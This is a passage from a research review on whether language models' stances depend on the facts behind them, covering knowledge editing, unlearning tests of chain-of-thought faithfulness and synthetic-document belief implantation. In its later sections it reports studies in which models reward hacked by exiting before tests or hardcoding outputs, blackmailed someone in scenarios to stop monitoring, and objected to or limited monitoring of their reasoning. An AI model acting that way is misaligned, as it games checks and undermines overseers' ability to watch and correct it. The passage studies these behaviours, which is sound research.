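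Sometimes the implied change is clear, and edits can still fail to produce it. Suppose a model considers it 90% likely that Halden's managers are careless if Halden caused the spill, and 30% likely if it didn't. The overall probability is

P(careless) = 0.9 × P(Halden did it) + 0.3 × P(Halden didn't)

If the model's confidence that Halden caused the spill falls from 95% to 5%, its probability that the managers were careless should fall from 87% to 33%. An edit that changes only the answer about the spill would leave that probability at 87%.

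Hase and colleagues measured this kind of failure. They trained a small model from scratch on sentences about people, places and organisations in a simplified world where some facts affected the probability of others, such as where someone studied affecting their likely occupation. Because they knew these probabilities, they could calculate what an ideal reasoner would conclude after each edit. In one case, they changed where Grace Stone Coates had studied, which should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician. The model learned the new place of study but not the new occupation. Across all the edits that should have changed the answer to a related question, the model stated the edited fact correctly 100% of the time and answered the related question correctly 1% of the time.

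The model had only 83 million parameters, and the researchers accept that a larger one might do better. They also edited it by training it briefly on the new sentence alone, rather than on 40,000 varied documents. Slocum and colleagues wrote long descriptions of each altered world, partly to settle in advance what else would be true in it. For Halden, the description could state that the regulator made a mistake and that Halden had hidden nothing. The model would then have a consistent story, but the experiment would no longer test the spill alone. It would also test the cover-up, the fine and anything in the documents that made Halden look unfairly treated.

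### How a shallow edit can make a stance look independent

Suppose an edited model answers "Ostrey" 95% of the time when asked who polluted the river, but keeps almost all of its disapproval of Halden. When the researchers ask why the town closed its bathing beach, the model still answers that Halden was to blame. The edit changed one answer and left the model's other information about the spill in place. That information could be supporting the disapproval, so the result doesn't show that the disapproval never depended on the spill.

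AlphaEdit is especially prone to this error because it is designed to leave everything else unchanged. That is useful for correcting a date, but a stance test needs to show whether the disapproval would change if all the model's beliefs about the spill changed. Researchers can't learn that from a method that leaves most of those beliefs intact.

Asking a model directly about a false fact doesn't show whether it can use that fact in other tasks. Slocum and colleagues trained some models on varied documents and others on paraphrases of a single description. Both groups did about equally well when asked about the false fact directly, but the models trained on paraphrases did much worse on tasks that required using it.

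Before measuring the stance, researchers should check that the Ostrey claim affects the model's answers on tasks other than direct questions about it. The model could write a timeline of pollution in the valley, estimate how much Ostrey will pay in compensation, or debug a database that matches companies to incidents. It should also keep to the claim when a user disputes it. None of these tests requires a judgement of Halden, so the model could pass them all whether or not its disapproval had changed.

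Researchers could vary how firmly they implant the claim, just as they can remove facts by degrees. In the experiments on 24 facts, belief usually appeared after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and it kept strengthening with more documents for the harder facts. Copies of the model trained on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents would probably range from barely affected to convinced. Researchers could then plot the copies' disapproval of Halden against their use of the Ostrey claim, provided the documents contained no criticism of Halden.

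Even a deep replacement may leave the old accusation in the model. After training on the false baking temperature, Qwen3-32B sometimes mentioned in its reasoning that 350°F was common advice before settling on 450°F. A model that believes Ostrey was guilty might likewise retain the information that people blamed Halden for years. This could sustain some disapproval of Halden, much as false information about a candidate still affects voters who accept the correction. Successful unlearning would remove the accusation too. If the disapproval survived replacement but disappeared after unlearning, and the matched controls changed little, the remembered accusation would be a likely explanation.

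## Can deleting a stated reason show whether a conclusion depends on it?

A model choosing between Halden and another firm may write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. It might write that the other firm is safer because Halden spilled waste into a river and hid the spill. The model may have relied on those reasons, or it may have been going to pick the other firm anyway and produced a plausible justification. Researchers have tested this for factual questions by making the model unlearn one sentence of the reasoning and checking whether its answer changes. This seems to be the published method closest to the Halden test, although it tests an answer instead of a stance.

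Earlier tests altered only the written reasoning, for instance by inserting a mistake. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, object that this leaves the information in the model's weights. A model could read a chain of thought with a fact deleted, recall the fact anyway and give the same answer. They therefore removed the information from the weights and asked for an answer without written reasoning.

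### Unlearning one sentence at a time

Tutek and colleagues used four small models from the Llama, Mistral and Phi families and four sets of multiple-choice questions, with about 230 questions from each. Two sets covered science and one covered sports. The fourth, StrategyQA, asks yes-or-no questions that require several facts, such as whether the rapper Eminem would do well at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The procedure had four steps:

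1. Each model answered every question twice, once directly and once after writing out its reasoning. The researchers kept only the questions where the two answers matched, because otherwise the direct answer probably came from some other reasoning.
2. Software split the reasoning into sentences, about six to nine per question on average.
3. A copy of the model unlearned one sentence through negative preference optimisation, with four sentences of reasoning from other questions as the retain set. Training targeted only the nouns, verbs, adjectives and numbers, because models that unlearned every word often lost the ability to write out reasoning.
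4. The copy answered the question again, directly.

To check that the sentence had become less likely, they calculated

efficacy = (p before − p after) / (p before)

where p is the probability of the sentence, adjusted for its length, given the question and the earlier sentences. Average efficacy ranged from 19% to 72%. They did not aim for 100%, which would probably have damaged the model's fluency. To check for damage, they gave each copy 20 other questions from the same set, and on average at least 95% of its answers stayed the same. Accuracy on a broad exam fell by at most 0.3 percentage points.

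Their main measure counts an answer as dependent on the reasoning if removing any one sentence changes it:

dependent = 1 if y⁽ⁱ⁾ ≠ y for at least one sentence i, and 0 otherwise

Here y is the original answer and y⁽ⁱ⁾ is the answer after the model has unlearned sentence i. A finer measure records how much probability the original answer loses:

shift for sentence i = p(y) − p⁽ⁱ⁾(y)

By the main measure, between 22% and 71% of answers depended on the reasoning, varying by model and question set. Only 8% to 32% of the sentences changed the answer when unlearned on their own. When the answer did change, the model's new written reasoning also supported a different option in 67% to 94% of the cases that another model judged, so the unlearning had evidently affected more than the choice of a letter.

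The sentences that most affected the models' answers were often not the ones people found convincing. Fifteen students rated how well 100 sentences supported the model's answer, and their ratings had a correlation of only 0.15 with the shift in probability. A model's disapproval of Halden might similarly depend on a fact that few people would consider a good reason.

Tutek and colleagues treat their score as a lower bound because an unchanged answer could mean that the unlearning failed, that the model had another route to the same answer, or that the stated reasoning played no part. This ambiguity is a bigger problem for a stance test, because the method is designed to detect dependence, while the most interesting result for Halden would be a stance that doesn't change.

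### How much of the change is damage?

Under the main measure, unlearning also has several chances to change an answer by accident. If each deletion had an independent 5% chance of changing the answer for reasons unrelated to the sentence's content, at least one of eight deletions would change it in 1 − 0.95⁸ = 34% of cases. The real figure should be lower, because the same uncertain answers would tend to change each time, but accidental changes could still account for much of the score.

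Mitsuhashi, Morio and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the Effects of Unlearning in Measuring Parametric Faithfulness of Chain-of-Thought*, measured this with two controls. In one, the model unlearned an irrelevant sentence of similar length, taken from the reasoning for another question. This shows how often the disruption of unlearning changes an answer by itself. In the other, the model unlearned the original sentence with its words shuffled, which shows how often suppressing the words is enough, without removing the claim they made. The corrected score is

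corrected score = share of answers changed − share changed by the control

The averages across the same four question sets were:

| Llama 3 model | Original sentence | Irrelevant sentence | Shuffled sentence | Corrected for irrelevant | Corrected for shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 67.6% | 45.6% | 51.0% | 22.0 | 16.6 |
| 8 billion parameters | 36.3% | 22.1% | 24.7% | 14.2 | 11.6 |
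| 70 billion parameters | 22.8% | 20.9% | 20.4% | 1.9 | 2.3 |

More than half of the apparent dependence disappeared in every model, and nearly all of it disappeared in the largest. On StrategyQA, the largest model changed its answer more often after unlearning irrelevant sentences (29.7%) than after unlearning its own reasoning (25.0%). In one case, a model that had chosen eyeglasses as an object that refracts light changed its answer after unlearning an unrelated sentence about things taking decades to decompose.

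The original sentence in that case was "Eyeglasses (A) are a great example of an object that refracts light". Unlearning it also changed the answer, but because the sentence states the answer, the change shows little about whether the model relied on any reason for it. Neither control corrects for this.

The correction is approximate. A model may be able to work out what a shuffled sentence said, so the control may remove some of the relevant information and make the corrected score too low. Subtraction can also undercount dependence. If damage alone changes 22.1% of the 8-billion-parameter model's answers, some of those answers may also have depended on the reasoning, but the test can't detect this. If damage and dependence on the reasoning occur independently, the dependent share is 1 − (1 − 0.363)/(1 − 0.221) = 18%, rather than the 14% given by subtraction. Mitsuhashi and colleagues also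 reused the 8-billion-parameter model's training settings for the largest model, and those settings may not have suited the larger model.

The controls also cast doubt on another argument for the original measure. Tutek and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.93 between efficacy and the share of answers that changed, and took this as a sign that the models' reasoning was generally faithful. But stronger unlearning also does more damage. In a trial with 30 StrategyQA questions, raising the learning rate for the 8-billion-parameter model increased the share of changed answers from 33% to 97%, but reduced the share of unrelated answers that stayed the same from 95% to 60%.

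### Comparison with tests that alter only the text

Tutek and colleagues found that unlearning changed more answers than inserting a mistake into the written reasoning in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set they tried. They suggest that tests that only edit the text underestimate how far models rely on their reasoning. This is less clear after Mitsuhashi and colleagues' subtraction. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, inserted mistakes changed 24% of answers on average, while the subtraction left 12 to 14% for unlearning. A fair comparison would also need a control for the inserted mistakes, since an odd sentence could distract a model whatever it is about.

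Another common test adds a hint to the question, such as that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer, and checks whether the reasoning mentions it. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, found that when a hint changed the answer of one of three small models, the reasoning failed to mention the hint at least 80% of the time. Researchers usually call such reasoning unfaithful. Yet when Zaman and Srivastava made Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters unlearn a sentence of this reasoning, its answer changed in at least half of the cases they could test. Some of those changes may come from damage to the model, because Zaman and Srivastava followed the original unlearning procedure.

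Zaman and Srivastava also replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots. A Gemma model was more sensitive to this than to unlearning, while a Llama model showed the opposite. The text-only test measures dependence on what the model has just written, and unlearning measures dependence on what it has stored, so their results need not match. Zaman and Srivastava argue that reasoning that doesn't mention the hint may be incomplete rather than false. A model can use the reasons it gives along with others it leaves out.

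The measures seem to be related. In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three models to write reasoning that scored well on one measure, then scored that reasoning on the other measures. Training for the unlearning measure raised scores on text-only measures in 47 of 55 comparisons, and training for text-only measures raised the unlearning score in 40 of 48. The unlearning measure took about 20 minutes per question, while the tests that alter the text took less than six seconds.

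### Asking the model why it disapproves of Halden

To apply the procedure to a stance, researchers could first have the model choose between equal bids, with written reasoning and without it, and keep the kinds of question on which it opposes Halden in both cases. They would then ask it many times why it disapproves, and sort the replies into facts, such as "Halden hid the spill", and evaluations, such as "Halden can't be trusted". An evaluation is part of the stance, so unlearning it would be like unlearning the sentence about eyeglasses. The disapproval might disappear simply because the researchers had deleted it.

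The researchers would have separate copies of the model unlearn one fact each, and another copy unlearn all of them. A fall in the probability of one sentence is not enough to show that a copy has unlearned a fact, so they would also need to ask indirect questions. They could also have a copy unlearn a shuffled version of the sentence, to test whether suppressing words like "waste" is enough to make the model's stance milder.

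The irrelevant facts for the matched control should be about Halden, not some other company. An experiment by Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, illustrates why, although it changed prompts instead of weights. Models chose among several options with short profiles and named something missing from an option they had rejected, such as a date of death. Rastogi then added a sentence supplying it. In the largest test with four options, this sentence drew the choice to the rejected option in 25 cases where an irrelevant one did not, and the reverse happened in 7. (A second group of models did not clearly reproduce the difference.)

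But irrelevant sentences had their own effect, which depended on where they appeared. In 36 cases with six options, an irrelevant sentence drew the choice to the rejected option, but the same sentence did not draw it to an option the model had never mentioned. The reverse happened in 9 cases. If unlearning works similarly, disturbing anything the model knows about Halden could affect its choice more than disturbing what it knows about a company that isn't bidding.

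The scoring would also have to change. The multiple-choice experiments record whether the model's top answer changes. A model that loses its only reasons to oppose Halden should become indifferent and pick it in about half of the equal bids, so any single choice has an even chance of staying the same. The stance score over many bids would show the shift. Most questions in these experiments also had right answers that depended on facts, but nobody can look up the right degree of disapproval. We therefore can't use a high score on science questions to estimate how often stances depend on stated reasons.

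### When each reason is enough by itself

Suppose the spill, the cover-up and the fine would each be enough for the model to reject Halden. Deleting any one of these facts would leave two sufficient reasons, so the deleted fact would seem not to matter. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that studies which disable one part of a neural network at a time systematically miss causes that are each sufficient for the same effect.

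Suppose the stance score is −0.60 at first and the neutral point is −0.05. Deleting any one of the three facts changes the score to −0.57, which leaves 95% of the stance. Deleting all three changes it to −0.10, which leaves 9%. The three single effects add up to about 16% of the disapproval, but deleting the facts together removes 91%. This gap indicates that the reasons can replace one another, provided that deleting three irrelevant facts from another copy of the model changes the score little.

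*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) states that if a model has k separate routes to an answer, each sufficient, removing one step can disrupt at most 1/k of them. Written reasoning often has this kind of redundancy. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) reports that more than 90% of the individual steps in four models' solutions to maths problems could be removed without changing the answer a judging model reached. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) found that models can recover the right answer from other steps even after losing an important one. The last two studies deleted steps from the text, so they don't show how often the stored reasons for a stance are redundant.

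Mitsuhashi and colleagues suggest that larger models may have more alternative routes to a conclusion, which would help explain the tiny corrected scores at 70 billion parameters. They did not test this. If they are right, single deletions would be least informative in larger models, which are the ones people use most.

Testing every combination of n facts takes 2ⁿ − 1 deletions, which is 7 for Halden's three facts but 1,023 for ten. Mueller suggests a greedy search, which would delete the most influential fact first, then the next. That search can't identify a first fact to delete if no single deletion changes the stance. Researchers could instead make copies of the model that each keep only one of the facts. If the copy that keeps only the fine still opposes Halden as strongly as before, the fine is enough by itself to sustain the stance. For ten facts, this adds 10 deletions to the 10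 single ones and the one that removes all ten, but it would miss reasons that work only in pairs.

Joint deletion has some precedent. Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2025), in *Rectifying Belief Space via Unlearning to Harness LLMs' Reasoning*, used gradient ascent on a whole set of beliefs behind a wrong answer, while strengthening the beliefs behind the right one. A Halden test should only delete, since strengthening facts in the company's favour would give the model new reasons to approve of it.

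Mueller adds that causes in neural networks often add up instead of fully replacing one another. If so, each deletion would weaken the disapproval slightly, and a stance score based on enough bids could detect the change even if the model's usual choice stayed the same.

### Reasons the model doesn't give

Even deleting all the stated reasons together tests only those reasons, and a model may leave out others that affect its conclusion. In an example from *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), adding one sentence about an applicant's religious affiliation changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision on a loan, although the financial details were identical. The model mentioned religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed.

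A model might likewise cite the spill when it actually disapproves of Halden for being a chemical company. Researchers can look for unstated reasons by changing one detail of the bids at a time, such as the company's industry, country or name. If describing Halden as a furniture maker reduces the model's disapproval more than unlearning the spill does, researchers should add Halden's industry to the list of supporting facts, even if the model never mentions it.

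## What happened to evaluations when beliefs or supporting information were changed?

No published experiment appears to have removed the facts behind a model's own stance and then checked whether the stance remained. The closest experiments each lack part of that test. Some give a model a new belief and measure how its evaluations change. Others remove sentences from a text the model is reading, or change a conclusion and see what happens to the reasons for it.

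### Adding a belief

The experiment closest to the full test changed what a model believed about the people who use AI assistants. *Social Priors* (Kumar, Eilender and Anderson, 2026) started from 1,625 realistic scenarios, such as a researcher asking an assistant to survey a field. Another model wrote sets of four documents that described the same task but gave the users different motives. In one version, researchers wanted to make findings accessible to their peers and to practitioners. In another, they left out contrary evidence to mislead their funders. In the other two, they wanted to advance their careers or just get the task done. Kumar and colleagues trained separate copies of Qwen3-32B on each version, with about 12,000 documents per copy.

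Each copy came to endorse its own documents' account of users. A probe trained to recognise true statements in the original model also rated that account truer than the other three. The researchers then measured trust with a game in which the model has $10 and can send some to another player. The amount sent triples, and the other player decides how much to give back.

When the other player was a person who had returned little in ten earlier exchanges, the copies trained on prosocial documents sent an average of $4.30 and those trained on antisocial documents sent $0.08. When a random device with the same record decided the return, the antisocial copies sent $7.19, so their low transfers were evidently a response to the other player being a person rather than to the risk of losing money.

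Another result suggests that this distrust involved more than predicting a low return. After ten generous exchanges with someone described as a user of AI assistants, both kinds of copy predicted that sending the full $10 would return about $15. The prosocial copies sent about $8.60, and the antisocial copies sent $3.70. If only the forecasts mattered, these amounts should have been similar. However, the antisocial copies may have been less certain of their forecast, and the researchers asked for the forecast and the payment in separate conversations.

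The antisocial copies also remained suspicious regardless of evidence about a particular user. Kumar and colleagues gave each copy an ambiguous request, preceded by five requests from the same user that suggested either good or bad intentions. In the other copies, the bad history raised the probability of inferring a hostile motive by 26 to 29 percentage points relative to the good one. The history made no difference in the antisocial copies because they inferred a hostile motive almost every time.

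Gloomy training text might make a model suspicious whatever the text is about. To test this, the researchers trained more copies on stories of good and bad luck that was nobody's fault. These copies described the person they were helping as manipulative 4% of the time, compared with 36% for the antisocial copies.

Comparing copies that had the same kind of training also helps account for the side effects of that training. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, found that training a finished model on synthetic documents roughly halved the average strength of its preferences between pairs of items, from 65 to 33 on a scale of 0 to 100. This kind of damage should affect all of Kumar and colleagues' copies about equally. The comparison with the original model is less clear. With no record available, even the antisocial copies sent strangers more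 money than the original model did, although they scored lower on a trust questionnaire. In a second model, OLMo 3.1, the antisocial copies sent less than the original ($1.10 compared with $2.30).

The experiment gave the model reasons for distrust but, unlike the Halden test, did not remove those reasons once the distrust existed. The documents may also have taught the distrust directly, because "exploiting others", like "reckless", both describes and condemns behavior. In a cleaner version, the documents would report only what users did, such as asking an assistant to leave three studies out of a review. Researchers could then have the distrustful copy unlearn those reports and play the trust game again.

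Changing a model's belief about itself can also change its evaluations. GPT-4.1 normally denies being conscious. In *Consciousness Cluster*, researchers trained it on 600 short examples to claim that it is conscious and has feelings, then tested 20 preferences that the examples never mentioned. The trained model sometimes expressed sadness about being shut down and objected to people monitoring its reasoning. When a simulated colleague asked it to contribute to a proposal for such monitoring, it sometimes added clauses to limit the monitoring.

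It is hard to tell whether those preferences depended on the claim to be conscious or came as part of a familiar character. Instructing the untrained GPT-4.1 to act as if it were conscious shifted its preferences in much the same directions, and by more. Conscious machines in stories often fear being switched off, so a model could have learned the belief and the preference together without the preference depending on the belief. Similarly, a model that learns that Ostrey caused a spill might start to complain about Ostrey's lorries because it has begun to write like an angry local newspaper.

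### Overriding an association the model already has

The disapproval of Halden is already in the model, so an experiment that tries to change an existing association is a closer match in that respect. Jose and Stastny tried this with the Llama 3.3 70B model that endorsed reward hacking but still became broadly misaligned after learning to do it. Its training documents presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix flaws in their tests. The model applied this idea in related tasks and judged its own reward-hacking answers more favourably than the original model did.

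Jose and Stastny taught the model to reward hack using 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests. The model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran, or by writing the expected outputs into its code. Models with and without the documents learned to do this almost every time. The researchers then scored the models' general misbehaviour as an average of ten measures. Eight came from conversations with an automated auditor. The other two came from scenarios in which the model could blackmail someone to prevent the installation of a monitoring system, or frame a colleague for breaking financial rules.

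All four runs with the documents scored higher than all five runs without them. This gives a p-value of 0.008, the lowest possible with so few runs. The documents had already raised the score on the blackmail scenario before the model learned to hack, but the gap remained when Jose and Stastny left that scenario out.

When a prompt during the programming training described reward hacking as acceptable in that setting, models that had not been trained on the documents learned to hack but misbehaved about as little as models that never learned to hack. Teaching a model the same idea through documents beforehand did not have this effect, even though the model endorsed the idea.

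Jose and Stastny also ran a positive control to check that documents can influence later learning. They trained the model on about 19,000 documents claiming that reward hackers prefer consequentialist reasoning, which judges an act by its results, when answering ethical questions. After learning to hack, this model gave consequentialist reasons much more often. Neither the documents alone nor the hacking alone had much effect.

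Jose and Stastny propose that the synthetic documents could create a new association but not override an old one. The model had presumably learned from its original training text, which was perhaps thousands of times longer than the documents, that people who cheat on tests tend to behave badly in other ways. They suggest that the documents even strengthened this old association, which would explain why the scores rose instead of staying the same.

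This explanation is based on one success and one failure in a single model, and the two cases differ in more than the age of the association. A preference for one style of ethical reasoning is narrower than a tendency to misbehave. The successful attempt also had to cause a change in the model, while the failed one had to prevent a change. The researchers say the control does not establish why one attempt worked and the other failed.

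The experiment has two gaps as a test of the Halden question. The documents taught an evaluation directly instead of changing facts that supported one, and the final scores measure general misbehaviour rather than the model's opinion of reward hacking. Its answers suggested that this opinion had become favourable.

Later training could still be a useful way to look for an old association. Suppose a model has lost its facts about Halden and now picks it in half of the equal bids. Researchers could train one copy to write routine letters on Halden's behalf, and another to write the same letters for an unknown chemical company. If the first copy became more tolerant of pollution than the second, the model would probably still associate Halden with wrongdoing, despite its neutral choices. This is speculative, because Jose and Stastny's result is about a much broader association than one between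 a single company and one kind of harm.

### Taking information out of a text

Geng and colleagues had models read political works of up to 80,000 words, then asked them survey questions on subjects such as gun control. Grok 4's stated positions shifted by 27.2%, and the positions implied by its actions shifted by 23.3%.

To find out which parts of the texts mattered, the researchers selected three conservative and three progressive works and ten of the questions. They used software that compares meanings to find the sentences closest to each question. The model then read either the text with those sentences blacked out or those sentences alone. The results included the following shifts in stated belief:

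| What the model read | Grok 4, conservative texts | DeepSeek-V3.1, conservative texts | DeepSeek-V3.1, progressive texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 90.0% | 16.7% | 10.0% |
| Text without the 10 closest sentences | 86.7% | 16.6% | 10.0% |
| Text without the 200 closest sentences | 90.0% | 6.7% | 27.8% |
| The 10 closest sentences alone | 76.7% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| The 200 closest sentences alone | 90.0% | 13.3% | 6.7% |

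Blacking out 200 relevant sentences made no difference to Grok 4's shift after reading conservative texts. Geng and colleagues conclude that the shifts come mainly from a text's broad framing rather than specific information about the topic. If that is right, a model could come to disapprove of Halden from the general tone of the coverage, and the facts about the spill might contribute little.

But for Grok 4, ten sentences on the topic were enough to produce most of the shift, and so was the rest of the text without them. Another possible explanation is that the text contained many reasons, each nearly sufficient by itself. If so, removing one set of sentences shows little about whether the model was using them.

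The results for DeepSeek-V3.1 are inconclusive because they depend on very few answers. Three texts and ten questions make 30 combinations, so if the researchers asked each question once per text, the fall from 16.7% to 6.7% is a difference of three answers. In the progressive texts, blacking out 200 sentences seemed to increase the shift, but this is more likely noise than a real effect.

The software could also have missed relevant sentences. For example, a description of a village that lost its only doctor may be a reason to support a health policy without resembling a question about that policy. Some works in the wider study, such as *The Conservative Mind*, were well known, and a model that retained a book's content from training could partly reconstruct the missing text.

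The main difference from the Halden test is that the researchers removed the sentences before the model read the text. This tests whether the model needs the sentences to form a new opinion, not whether an existing opinion survives without them. Removing them afterwards would not solve the problem, because a model answers each request using only its weights and the text it is given. Once the sentences are gone, having read them can't affect its answer unless it wrote something down that is still in the text. If the model had first written "I wouldn't trust this company", researchers could delete the article, keep that remark and see whether it still influenced a choice of bids. That would be a crude version of the running total in the on-line account, but it would not test stances in the weights.

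### Changing the conclusion but not the reasons

The remaining experiments do the reverse, changing a conclusion and observing what happens to the information around it. In *Can Factual Opinions Be Edited (Manipulated) in Large Language Models?*, Cao, Yin and colleagues (2026) collected 2,178 documented opinions of 261 public figures, such as a politician's opposition to a tax, and separately edited each one into its opposite. Like the mayor's distrust of Halden, these opinions are facts about other people, not the model's own stances.

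The researchers tried eight methods on two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. An answer scored 0 if it did not state the new opinion, 1 if it stated the opinion without proper support, and 2 if it stated the opinion with consistent evidence. ROME, which changes what a model recalls about a subject, averaged 0.99 on Llama and 1.30 on Mistral. In one case, Mistral stated that Kamala Harris supports an absolute right to gun ownership, then cited a bill to ban assault weapons that it said she had co-written.

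Edited models could also return to the original opinion when they considered the old evidence. When Llama had to choose the figure's opinion from a list, it picked the edited one 94.5% of the time, but it succeeded only 33.0% of the time when it had to analyse the evidence first. Some of that drop comes from stricter scoring, since the analysis also had to support the edited opinion. But the edited models also tended to return to the original opinion when challenged. After one kind of fine-tuning, Llama's average score fell from 1.00 to 0.48 when a user insisted that the figure was known to hold the opposite view.

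Cao and colleagues then asked each edited model for evidence supporting its new opinion. The models made this evidence up, and the researchers edited the original model again with both the opinion and the evidence. The new opinions held up better when edited in with matching evidence. With ROME, Llama's score rose from 0.99 to 1.64, and its success after analysing the evidence rose from 33.0% to 73.1%.

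This suggests a risk in testing a copy of the model that researchers have trained to stop disapproving of Halden. The copy might treat Halden neutrally in quick choices, but recall the spill when it reasons and turn the company down again. That would show that the model can rebuild its disapproval from the facts, but not that the original disapproval depended on them, since a model can store an evaluation and also be able to reach the same one by reasoning.

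The edits were too imprecise to separate opinions cleanly from evidence. After ROME edits, Llama's average score on other opinions about the same figures fell from 1.73 to 0.08. Editing one opinion about Halden could likewise disrupt nearly everything else the model says about the company.

*CounterMoral* (Ripa and Davies, 2026) edited moral judgements instead of facts about someone's opinion. It used GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, and about 1,200 short statements drawn from four ethical traditions. For example, it edited the model to complete a sentence about cheating on an exam with "creativity" instead of "dishonesty". It then reworded the statements and measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how often the new judgement was still the model's top prediction.

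ROME scored 1.0 on the original wording. It scored 0.79 with a different verb, such as "showcases" for "demonstrates", but only 0.27 with a different description of the act, such as "committing academic dishonesty" for "cheating". LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the model, scored 0.93 with a different verb and 0.86 with a different description.

Ripa and Davies suggest that moral judgements may be spread more widely through a model than facts are. Their results only weakly support this, because they did not edit any facts for comparison. They also give a simpler explanation for ROME's low score, which is that the method attaches the new judgement to the phrase that names the act, and a reworded description no longer contains that phrase. An edit to a fact could fail in the same way.

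The test is also a narrow measure of a stance, because the model only had to predict the next word, not make a choice or defend a view. Some edits did not turn approval into disapproval. One changed what funding wildlife conservation protects from "biodiversity" to "tourism", and both are reasons to fund it. The experiment also did not test whether the edited model could still state facts about the acts correctly. Such a test could have shown that the evaluation changed while the facts remained, which is half of a double dissociation.

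Any such measure has to allow for the possibility that a changed evaluation makes a model withhold facts. Wu and colleagues trained models on reactions written from the belief that the model was incapable. These models were about three to six times as likely as models trained on the opposite belief to say "I don't know" to factual questions they could answer correctly. That evaluation was of the model itself, so a new stance on Halden would probably have a smaller effect. Researchers should still test a copy's knowledge of the spill with multiple-choice questions before concluding that it lost the facts along with the stance.

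### When does an evaluation follow a changed belief?

The interventions in all four experiments, which involved edited opinions, edited moral judgements, blacked-out texts and documents on reward hacking, left something in place that they might have changed. In two of the experiments, a different intervention on the same material had a greater effect. Editing in matching evidence made the new opinions hold up better, and LoRA extended the new moral judgements to other descriptions of the same act. Much of the apparent separation between evaluations and the information that supports them therefore came from the method, not from how the models store evaluations.

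A narrow intervention can't explain the reward hacking result, because the model had read 56,000 varied documents. Jose and Stastny's distinction between new and old associations may explain that result, and it also fits the copies of GPT-4.1 that acquired new preferences along with a new belief. It fits Kumar and colleagues' results less well, because their models must have had some expectations about users before the training, and the antisocial documents overrode them. Those expectations may have been weak, since ordinary text contains little about what most users of AI assistants intend, but nobody has measured how strong an association must be before synthetic documents fail to change it.

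Researchers could test whether the strength of the old association matters by running the Halden test on companies that differ in how much people have written about them. If replacing the facts about a company changes the model's stance only when the company is obscure, the strength of the association probably matters. Researchers would need to confirm that the replacement worked equally well for every company, since false facts are also harder to implant when they contradict a large amount of text.

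In these experiments, stated conclusions and old associations outlasted many partial interventions. A stance on a famous company would therefore probably survive the removal of a few facts whether or not it had depended on them, so its survival would be weak evidence. A shift to neutral would be more surprising, and stronger evidence about what the stance had depended on, if the matched control barely changed and the model still gave clear answers about the company.

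## How are facts and stances entangled in language models?

The Halden test assumes that researchers can remove facts without directly removing any of the stance. This assumption fails when the two are entangled, meaning that researchers cannot change one without affecting the other. Facts and stances can be entangled through the meanings of words, the texts a model learns from, or the activations behind its answers. Each kind of entanglement distorts the test differently, and a check that detects one can miss the others.

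### Words that describe and condemn

"Cruel" and "selfish" both describe and evaluate an action, while "bad" and "wrong" evaluate it but give little idea of what happened. Philosophers call concepts like cruelty and selfishness thick, a label that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* traces to Bernard Williams's *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). Calling an act selfish usually condemns it, but also implies that the person put their own interests ahead of other people's. Williams held that a thick concept applies only if certain things are true, and that it often gives someone a reason to act.

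"Halden covered up the spill" means that the company knew about the spill and kept quiet, and also that it did wrong. "Halden hid the spill" is milder but still suggests guilt. If a model unlearns either sentence and its disapproval of Halden weakens, the researchers may have removed a reason for the disapproval or deleted part of the disapproval itself.

Some philosophers, including Hare, Blackburn, and Elstein and Hurka, think that the descriptive and evaluative parts of a thick concept are separable. On their view, researchers could split the sentence into "Halden knew about the spill for 17 days before telling the regulator" and "that was wrong", then remove only the first. The word "lewd" gives this view some support, because someone who rejects the sexual morality behind the word can agree that an act was an overt sexual display and see nothing bad in it.

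Williams and Hilary Putnam (2002) thought that description and evaluation are fused in a thick concept. Philosophers who agree often cite an argument by John McDowell. If the description were separable, an outsider could learn to apply "lewd" correctly to new cases without understanding why anyone objects to lewd acts, which McDowell thought impossible. Stephan Burton's analysis avoids the objection by treating "selfish" as roughly "bad because of some particular way of putting oneself first". The general description no longer determines which acts count as selfish, but the evaluation is still a distinct part of the meaning.

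The dispute matters less for Halden than it might seem, because researchers need a neutral description of only one event, and dates and documents will usually provide it. In practice, however, a model can represent that event both neutrally and as a "cover-up", which makes testing harder. It may still associate Halden with the word after unlearning the dates, or treat the dates as evidence of wrongdoing after unlearning the word.

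Comparing the two wordings would show how much the choice of wording matters. Suppose one copy of the model unlearns the dated account and loses 10% of its disapproval beyond the matched control, while another unlearns "Halden covered up the spill" and loses 30%. If both copies do equally badly on indirect questions about what Halden knew and when, the second copy's extra loss probably comes from the condemnation in "covered up". A researcher who used only that wording would overestimate how much the stance depended on the fact.

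### Texts that take a side

A model can learn even a neutral fact mostly from texts that aren't neutral. If nearly every article about the spill condemns Halden, the model learns the event and the condemnation together.

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, found that training a model on facts can give it a political lean. They studied reward models, which score texts so that developers can train another model to write higher-scoring ones. They trained Pythia models of three sizes to score true statements above false ones, using four datasets that covered scientific facts, facts from Wikipedia, common misconceptions and everyday knowledge. They then used these reward models to score 13,855 pairs of political statements, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic. The left-leaning statements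 scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and dataset, and the gap was usually larger in larger models.

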